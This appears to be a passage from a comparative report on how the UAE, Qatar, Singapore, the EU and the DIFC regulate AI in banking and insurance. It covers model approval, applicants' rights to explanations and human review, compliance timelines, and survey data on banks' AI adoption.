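In Singapore, firms rate their own systems, much as they do in the UAE. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published draft guidelines asking firms to keep an inventory of their AI and assess the risk of each use, according to the press release in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). MAS gave firms three factors to consider: the impact of the AI, its complexity and how far they rely on it. The UAE note offers less help because it sets no scale.

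Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026) describes the DIFC's Regulation 10 as a framework for personal data processed by autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. It applies across sectors, so a hospital and a lender in the zone follow the same rules. The zone's data protection law treats automated profiling as high-risk if it leads to decisions that seriously affect people. A credit model easily fits that description, and a motor claims model may too.

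### Does a regulator have to approve the model?

The Qatari guideline requires yearly reporting, and its prior approval requirement covers more than the high-risk systems that summaries often mention. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Guideline on Regulating the use of Artificial Intelligence* mentions approval only for high-risk systems, but Pinsent Masons and the Library of Congress both report that firms need it before they launch a new AI system. The Library of Congress adds the words "as a provider", which suggests that a bank needs approval for any system it develops itself. For systems it buys, licenses or outsources, the extra controls appear to apply only to high-risk ones.

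The yearly reporting comes from a register in which firms must record details of all their AI systems, including the risks, the impact assessment and the supplier. They must give this information to their central bank every year and whenever it asks. The UAE central bank also recommends an inventory, but firms provide it only when an examiner asks.

Despite its title, Qatar's "guideline" requires banks to get approval, which is hard to reconcile with voluntary guidance. A Qatari bank that launched its own credit model without seeking approval would have broken a clear instruction, while a UAE bank that launched one without a bias test would have departed from a recommendation.

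The EU's AI Act doesn't require a regulator's approval for credit models. The developer checks its own system against the Act, signs a declaration that it complies and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can inspect it later. This is quicker than Qatar's procedure, but it relies on the developer to assess its own model honestly.

In the DIFC, a system used for high-risk processing has to meet audit and certification requirements, according to *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. These requirements may change. Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy* reports that the DIFC consulted until 18 July 2026 on amendments to Regulation 10 and on a new Regulation 11 on accreditation and certification.

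Approval lets a regulator stop a bad model before it is used to refuse anyone. But it shows only that the model looked acceptable when it was examined, and models drift. If 50 firms each submitted six systems a year and each system took an examiner a week, the regulator would also need six or seven full-time examiners just for this work. And if an approved model later turned out to be biased, the bank would certainly cite the approval to contest a fine.

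### What can a refused customer demand?

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of individual decisions. If a lender rejects an applicant on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, she can demand a clear explanation of the part the AI played and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A lender can't refuse to explain just because it disagrees that the decision harms her.

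A UAE borrower can already demand a reason for a refusal under the Consumer Protection Standards. A reply such as "Your existing debts are too high" would probably be enough. Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the bank would also have to explain that a model scored the application at 41, that the bank automatically refuses anything below 50 and that no employee looked at the file. The customer could then judge whether it is worth asking for a person to review the application.

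The EU's right to an explanation doesn't include a right to human review, but other EU laws do. One is Article 22 of the data protection regulation. Another is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which lets a borrower ask for human intervention whenever a lender used automated processing to assess her. She can get an explanation, give her side and ask the lender to review the decision. This right applies even if the decision was only partly automated, so a lender can't avoid it by having an employee sign off on the score. Member states were due to apply these rules, which don't cover mortgages, from 20 November 2026.

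DIFC customers can object to a decision based solely on automated processing and ask for a manual review. As Baker McKenzie explains, this right doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A lender would probably rely on the first exception. It would then have to argue that it needed automation to offer the loan, which is hard if its competitors still use loan officers.

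Singapore's position is closer to the UAE's. In 2018, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) published principles on fairness and ethics that recommended channels for customers to appeal against AI-driven decisions. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) covers the November 2025 draft guidelines, which added controls on fairness, human oversight and testing. These are instructions to firms that customers can't enforce.

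### Duties on the company that built the model

The EU's rules differ most from the others in how they treat suppliers. If a bank buys a credit model, the AI Act puts most of the technical duties on the company that developed it. That company must manage the model's risks, check its training data, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The bank must follow the developer's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff, keep the logs and tell applicants that it uses the model. It must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before it first uses the model.

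The UAE and Singapore regulate AI developers only through the financial institutions that use their products. Singapore's institutions are accountable for AI that third parties develop, operate or provide, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). The UAE note takes the same approach. A small finance company in Sharjah therefore has to negotiate for documents that the developer would have to give a lender in Lyon by law. If the developer also sells in Europe, it will have to write those documents anyway, so the Sharjah company should ask for a copy.

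### Why the strictest rules start last

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). One reason was that firms didn't yet have the technical standards they need to comply. The right to an explanation applies only to high-risk systems, so customers probably can't count on it before December 2027 either.

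Singapore has also given firms time. MAS issued its guidelines on 7 October 2026, and they start to take effect a year later (Xinhua, *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions*, 2026). The expectations on oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, while the life-cycle controls on the models themselves, which include testing, apply from October 2028 (Digital Policy Alert, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*).

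Firms in Singapore also have more practical help. In March 2026 MAS published a handbook, written with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, that includes case studies. The UAE central bank gave firms no worked examples.

MAS says of its guidelines in general that ignoring them is not an offence and carries no civil penalty, but may affect how risky it considers the firm. The UAE note probably works in much the same way. Under the EU AI Act, a firm that breaks the main duties for high-risk systems faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

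But the UAE's binding consumer protection rules allow a fine of up to AED 1 billion. A bank would need a turnover of about US$9 billion before a fine of 3% of turnover exceeded that. A UAE bank whose model discriminates against women could therefore face a larger maximum fine than many European banks. A European bank can also be fined for poor documentation or missing logs even if nobody has shown that its model discriminates. Such a fine is much less likely in the UAE.

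### One credit model in five places

Suppose a banking group builds its own AI model to decide personal loan applications and wants to launch it in March 2027 through licensed businesses in all five places.

**In the UAE outside the free zones,** the bank doesn't need approval to launch the model, but it must validate it under the Model Management Standards and give refused applicants a reason. Under the guidance note, the bank should also rate the model's risk, test it for bias, tell applicants about it and let them ask for human involvement or an explanation.

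In Qatar, a financial institution must apply to the central bank before it launches an AI model. A launch planned for March has to wait if the central bank hasn't answered by then. The institution must also enter the model in its own register and report on it each year.

**In Singapore,** the new guidelines won't yet be in effect, so the bank could launch without following them. That would be foolish, because MAS will expect proper oversight seven months later and the life-cycle controls a year after that, and it is much easier to record how a model was built while the people who built it are still around.

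**In the EU,** the duties for high-risk systems won't apply in March 2027. They may not apply in 2028 either, because the Act exempts systems already in service when the duties start, until their design changes significantly. If the bank launches in January 2028 instead, it has the duties of both a developer and a user, since it built the model itself. It must then complete the risk management, documentation, self-assessment, registration and fundamental rights assessment before it makes any loans. A bank with a nearly finished model has a strong incentive to launch it in November 2027, even if the model isn't ready. In either case, an applicant can ask for a human review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

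**In the DIFC,** Regulation 10 has been in force since 1 September 2023, according to Clyde & Co's *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023). The bank must give applicants a clear notice about the system, meet the certification requirements for high-risk processing and appoint an officer responsible for it. The UAE note probably doesn't cover a business licensed only in the DIFC.

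A financial group operating in the EU, the UAE and Qatar could build one model that works in all three places. It would follow the EU's documentation rules and the UAE's bias tests, and plan its timetable around Qatar's approval process, since it can't control how long approval takes. It would still need separate letters to customers, because they can ask for different things in each place.

### Binding law for the state, guidance for banks

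In December 2026 the UAE government issued a federal decree-law on the use of AI by federal bodies. It requires some of what the central bank only recommends to banks.

Federal bodies must assess and classify the risks of an AI system before and during its use. If the system plays a material role in preparing a decision that legally affects someone, the body must tell that person, subject to confidentiality and security. AI may not exercise a body's discretionary powers, but it may analyse a case and help prepare a recommendation, according to TAG 91.1's *UAE issues law regulating use of AI in federal entities*. People keep any existing legal right to object, appeal or ask for a review.

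As with the central bank's note, a headline about the UAE's decree-law on AI in federal bodies makes the human review requirement sound stricter than it is. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) says that AI decisions "need human review". Al Bayan's fuller Arabic report, *الإمارات.. مرسوم بقانون اتحادي لتنظيم استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الجهات الاتحادية* (2026), describes review and oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy. It also says that different forms of oversight are allowed, so an official may not have to read every file.

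Al Bayan also reports two large exclusions. The decree-law doesn't apply to private companies or free zones, so it doesn't help customers of private banks. It also excludes AI that only generates content, analyses information or makes suggestions, and can't independently choose a course of action or carry out a procedure with other tools. For example, the law might not cover a model that only scored applicants for a federal housing programme. It would cover software that also asked for missing documents, chose which applications to reject and sent the letters.

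Someone in Ajman who is refused a housing grant by that software must be told that AI played a material role, but any right to a reason depends on the law on housing grants. If a bank's AI refuses her a loan, the bank must give her a reason and should, but need not, tell her that AI played a material role.

The state could reasonably be held to stricter rules than banks, because people can't switch governments the way they can switch banks. Government bodies also need a legal basis for their decisions. Part of the decree-law's purpose is to provide one by letting them use AI without amending every separate statute, a permission banks never needed.

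### Principles or binding rules?

Regulators and the industry mostly argue for principles. Ho Hern Shin, a deputy managing director of MAS, defended the Singapore draft as proportionate and risk-based, according to Fintech News Singapore's *MAS AI Risk Management Guidelines*. ASIFMA, a trade association for financial firms in Asia, strongly supported the draft's aim in its reply to MAS (2026). Commenting on the UAE guidance, Mustafa Domanic, a consultant, told Reddy that guidance usually speeds up responsible adoption by giving banks more certainty about what it looks like.

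The main argument for principles is that AI changes quickly. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). It can add that guidance without going to parliament, whereas the EU had to amend a statute even to change a date.

Principles also suit small firms. A finance company with one credit model and 15 employees can follow the UAE note with a short policy, an annual test and a named person in charge. The EU makes some allowances for small companies, but it would still expect this one to produce the same kinds of documents as a large bank.

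Complying with principles can still take a lot of work, though. In an article republished by Conventus Law, Linklaters called the Singapore draft less prescriptive than the EU AI Act but expected firms to need "major compliance uplift exercises". Vague expectations can also cost a firm more than a clear rule, because the firm has to guess how much will satisfy an examiner.

Consumer groups tend to want binding rules. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, argued in 2021 that the EU's first draft of the AI Act gave consumers too few rights, and asked for rights to an explanation and to redress. That criticism applies more strongly to the UAE note, because its principles are a matter between the firm and its supervisor. A customer whose bank ignores a principle has to rely on the supervisor to notice.

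Qatar's central bank governor, Sheikh Bandar bin Mohamed bin Saoud Al Thani, took a position between the two before his guideline came out. "Regulations are very important," he said in Gulf Times' *QCB plans to issue first guidelines on how to adapt AI* (2024), because they help firms adopt AI and reduce the risks. But he planned to consult the firms, start with guidelines, and perhaps add a wider framework for data, AI and models later.

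The adaptability argument is strong for technical matters but much weaker for what a refused customer can ask for. Nobody knows the right measure of fairness for every credit model, and a statute that picked one in 2026 might be outdated by 2028. But a rule that a person must reconsider an application if the applicant asks will make as much sense in ten years as it does now, whatever kind of model made the decision. It would cost a small lender little, since few applicants are likely to ask. The EU has put that rule into its consumer credit law, where the delay to the AI Act doesn't affect it, and the UAE central bank could do the same by adding a clause to its Consumer Protection Standards.

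## How do UAE banks and insurers use AI, and what has the guidance changed?

Large UAE banks use AI to help employees with routine work, find security flaws and give customers investment information, and they plan to use it much more widely. It is hard to attribute any of this to the guidance note, because some of the work began well before February 2026 and the most detailed survey covers the DIFC, which has a different regulator.

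### What is running, and what is only announced

Emirates NBD, Dubai's largest bank by assets, had more than 150 AI initiatives under way in November 2026, 65 of them in production, according to Hancock (2026) in *How AI Is Transforming Dubai's Banking Sector*. The bank has committed about half of its technology budget to AI.

The total of 65 doesn't show how many of these systems decide on loans or speak to customers. One could be a search tool for ten employees, while another could screen every card payment. Under the guidance note, banks should do much more for some systems than for others, so a bank with five AI systems could have more to do than one with 50.

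In October 2026 Emirates NBD also began running OpenAI's GPT models on infrastructure inside the UAE. It plans to use them in customer service, risk management and financial crime prevention. Hancock links the local hosting to the country's data residency and privacy laws, which bind banks whether or not they follow the note.

A month later the bank launched an AI service for customers. TradeArabia's *Emirates NBD, Bridgewise launch AI-powered market insights* (2026) reported that it would give customers who invest through the ENBD X app real-time market insights. Under the note, the bank should tell them that AI is involved. The service probably makes no high-impact decisions, because reading about a share doesn't affect anyone's access to a financial product. But if it recommended a particular fund to a customer, the binding rules on advice could apply.

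First Abu Dhabi Bank (FAB) is harder to assess because reports describe its work on AI agents differently. Its chief executive, Hana Al Rostamani, said the bank had given Microsoft's Copilot assistant to all employees in 2025. Khaleej Times' *First Abu Dhabi Bank posts record Dh21.11b profit* reports that she also cited the "deployment" of more than 30 uses of AI agents. But TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026) described more than 30 such uses as "progressing", which could include some that the bank was still testing. The safer reading is that FAB was working on more than 30 and had some in use.

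| System | Bank | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot for all employees | FAB | Running |
| 65 AI systems of various kinds | Emirates NBD | Running |
| GPT models hosted in the UAE | Emirates NBD | Running, with wider use planned |
| Market insights for investors | Emirates NBD | Launched in November 2026 |
| More than 30 uses of AI agents | FAB | Some running, others possibly in testing |
| AI for compliance and wealth management | Commercial Bank of Dubai | Partnerships announced in November 2026 |
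| Ideas from an "Agentathon" | FAB | Concepts for possible future use |

The last two rows describe plans that could easily be mistaken for working services. Commercial Bank of Dubai signed agreements with Silent Eight to strengthen its compliance and risk management and with Comarch to develop its wealth platform, but a signed agreement doesn't mean the software is in use yet. FAB's Agentathon produced concepts that Zawya said were expected to inform future projects, so none of them should count as an agent that customers can use.

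AI has also given banks more security work. Miguel Rio-Tinto, who runs Emirates NBD's technology, told Hancock that the bank had to evaluate about 1,000 critical security flaws a month in early 2025 and about 15,000 in October 2026, as AI models got better at finding them. If each flaw took an employee 15 minutes, the bank would have needed about two full-time employees for this work in early 2025 and 23 in October 2026. The bank now uses one of OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in its own systems.

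None of these figures covers insurers, so they can't show how many claims AI settles or rejects in the UAE.

### The survey of firms in the DIFC

The DFSA, the DIFC's financial regulator, has surveyed firms there about AI every year since 2024. It sent out its 2025 survey in June, and 661 firms replied, or 88% of those asked. They worked in banking, capital markets, wealth and asset management, and fintech (DFSA, 2025). Many probably have few ordinary borrowers, so the results are at best a rough guide to how a high-street bank in Sharjah uses AI.

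Just over half of the firms, 345, used AI. The most widely reported finding was a 166% rise in the number of firms using generative AI, from 119 in 2024 to 317 in 2025. That slightly overstates the change, because fewer firms (544) answered the first survey. The share of respondents using generative AI rose from 22% to 48%.

Most firms used AI in their internal operations before they used it with customers. The DFSA found that 297 firms used it internally, in areas such as human resources, legal work and finance. A minority of the firms with AI used it for customer engagement, sales and other activities that could affect outsiders (109 according to the report's text, 146 according to its chart). The number of firms that had deployed AI across a considerable share of a business area rose from 41 to 121.

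Sixty percent of all respondents had some kind of governance structure for AI, as did 70% of those that used it. Of the AI users, 72 (21%) had no clear accountability for it. The DFSA also writes that almost 90% of firms had given someone responsibility for AI, but that figure appears to count all 661 respondents, nearly half of which did not use AI. The 21% figure is therefore more useful.

The DFSA repeated the survey in 2026, with answers due by 27 August, according to Penta's *AI adoption in the DIFC is running ahead of accountability* (2026). The Arabic news site 24.ae reported some of the results in November in *الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي يصل إلى 67% من الشركات المشاركة في "استطلاع دبي* (2026).

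| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 33% | 52% | 71% |
| Firms that use generative AI | 22% | 48% | 67% |
| Generative AI users that apply it to work that could affect customers or other outsiders | – | 33% | 36% |
| AI users with a governance framework | – | 70% | 61% |

Al Bayan gives the 67% as a share of firms that use AI, not of all firms. That can't be right if the rest of the series is correct, because it would mean about 48% of all firms used generative AI, the same as the year before.

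About 24 of every 100 firms used generative AI in work that could affect customers or other outsiders in 2026, up by half from about 16 in 2025. The third row shows hardly any increase because its percentages are of a group of firms that grew a lot between the two years.

The share of AI-using firms with a governance framework fell from 70% to 61%, even though more firms had one, because the number using AI without a framework grew faster. In 2025, about 36 of every 100 firms used AI with a framework and 16 used it without one. A year later, the numbers were about 43 and 28. The DFSA may have worded the question differently in the two years, so the fall in that share is less certain than the rise in AI use.

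Only 41% of AI users kept a register of their AI uses, similar to the inventory the UAE central bank recommends, and another 31% were preparing one.

Of the firms surveyed, 14% were running AI agents. Mark Steward, the DFSA's chief executive, said that overseeing an agent starts with deciding what information and tools it can reach, what it may do and how the firm will step in. This fits the central bank's advice on stopping a system, but an agent's mistake can do more harm than a chatbot's wrong answer. An agent that misunderstands a customer might send her rent to the wrong account, and switching it off afterwards won't recover the money.

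### Where the central bank wants more AI

Most of the note is about limiting harm, but two parts favour using AI. Section 5(e) supports using AI against fraud and money laundering where feasible. Section 10 encourages firms to test systems in sandboxes and supports sharing good practice and publishing case studies.

Detecting money laundering is a good use for AI because simple rules flag so many innocent people. Suppose a bank handles a million transfers a month, of which 100 are laundering. Its rules, such as flagging any transfer above a set amount, produce 5,000 alerts and catch 60 of the 100. If an AI model produced 2,000 alerts and caught 80, investigators would have 3,000 fewer alerts to review and would find 20 more laundering transfers.

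Even so, 1,920 of the model's 2,000 alerts would be about innocent customers. An analyst should therefore review an alert before the bank freezes the account, unless the delay would let the money be moved out of reach.

A bank can also easily reject a better model. Suppose the old rules caught 60 cases, and the model catches 45 of those plus 35 that the rules missed, for a total of 80. If the bank tests the model on past records, it knows about only the 60 cases the rules caught, so the model appears to catch 45 cases to the rules' 60. To discover the other 35, investigators have to follow up the model's new alerts.

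The words "where feasible" allow a firm to decide against AI. A small exchange house with 300 transfers a day could reasonably keep relying on simple rules and an experienced employee. The law still requires it to detect money laundering.

Two months after the note, the CBUAE (2026) issued four guidance documents and two best-practice manuals on financial crime, covering topics such as customer checks, trade and staff training. Its announcement doesn't mention AI, so the package isn't evidence that the central bank has built on Section 5(e).

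The sandboxes in Section 10 let a firm make mistakes on a small scale. For example, a bank might test an agent that moves customers' spare money into savings. With 200 volunteers and a limit of AED 500 per transfer, one faulty round of transfers could misplace at most AED 100,000. With 400,000 customers and the same limit, it could misplace up to AED 200 million.

A small trial will probably miss rare faults, though. If the agent fails for one customer in 5,000 because of something about their accounts, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 200 volunteers will be affected, but a full launch would affect about 80 people. A bank that leaves the sandbox without any recorded faults should therefore still expand in stages.

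Case studies could be the most useful part of Section 10, because firms want them. In the DFSA's 2025 survey, 459 of 661 respondents asked for practical guidance on using and governing AI, and 526 wanted to know how existing rules apply to it. But banks have more reason to publish their successes than to describe models they had to withdraw, even though the withdrawn models would teach other banks more. The central bank could collect these cases during its examinations and publish them without naming the banks.

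### How the industry received the note

The public reaction was favourable, but much of it came from advisers. Three days after the announcement, Reddy quoted Mustafa Domanic of the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Anamika Jain of Mercer and Benjamin Ward of the insurance broker Marsh. All three companies belong to the same American group and sell services to financial firms that have to manage AI. These advisers' approval is poor evidence of what a bank's compliance officer or the owner of an exchange house thought.

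Domanic said that the usual ways of validating a model are hard to apply to large language models from outside suppliers, and he expected the guidance to influence which suppliers banks choose. He also doubted that some banks could find representative data, because some of their applications rely on data from other countries. For example, a fraud model trained on European card payments might flag a monthly transfer to Kerala as suspicious, even though thousands of the bank's customers make one.

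Ward warned that firms' own insurance might not cover AI mistakes. A standard cyber policy mainly covers attacks and data breaches, and a professional indemnity policy covers claims over poor service. If a credit model wrongly refused 300 people and they sought compensation, the bank could find that neither policy paid. Ward suggested specific policy extensions, cover for the cost of dealing with regulators, and indemnities from suppliers. Marsh earns money from arranging insurance, but a bank can check his point by asking its insurer.

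None of the three complained that the note was vague, costly or too demanding for small firms. But the certainty Domanic praised applies more to the note's general direction than to details such as how to measure fairness, which the note leaves open.

Two lawyers at Pinsent Masons were also positive. Martin Hayward told Out-Law that the approach was proportionate and risk-based. Marie Chowdhry said that AI-driven decisions are expected to meet the same fairness standards as traditional ones, which should reassure banks that already treat their customers well.

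### Has the note changed what firms do?

The banks' announcements are weak evidence that the guidance has changed how they use AI. FAB (2026) described a shift from experiments to "production-grade AI" on 17 February, six days after the central bank issued the guidance and six days before the central bank announced it. FAB could not have given every employee an AI assistant and built dozens of agents in six days, and Al Rostamani dated much of this work to 2025.

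The DFSA's surveys suggest what might have happened without the note, because the note probably doesn't apply to firms licensed only in the DIFC. The share of DIFC firms using AI rose by 19 percentage points between the 2025 and 2026 surveys. If use onshore rose by a similar amount, the most likely causes would be better and cheaper models. A rise in governance onshore would be better evidence of the note's effect, because the share of AI users with a governance framework seems to have fallen in the DIFC. The comparison would still be imperfect, because some groups work in both places, and any that followed the note everywhere would make its effect look smaller than it was.

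Other rules also make it hard to tell what the guidance has changed. A bank that started asking customers in 2026 whether they would accept sales calls from an AI agent was probably obeying the Telemarketing Regulation. One that tested how it would cope without its fraud model may have been preparing for the new operational risk rules, and one that set up a committee to oversee models could have been responding late to the 2022 Model Management Standards. All three changes would be consistent with the AI guidance, but binding rules explain them better.

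Changes that no binding rule requires would be much better evidence that the guidance had an effect. The clearest would be a bank letting loan applicants opt out of AI decisions for the first time after February 2026. Another would be a bank adding a promise of human review to its terms and conditions. Customers receive those terms, so anyone could compare the January and December versions.

Some effects may never become public. If an insurer tested its claims model because of the note, found that it rejected too many valid claims from one group and withdrew it, the insurer would have little reason to tell anyone except its supervisor.
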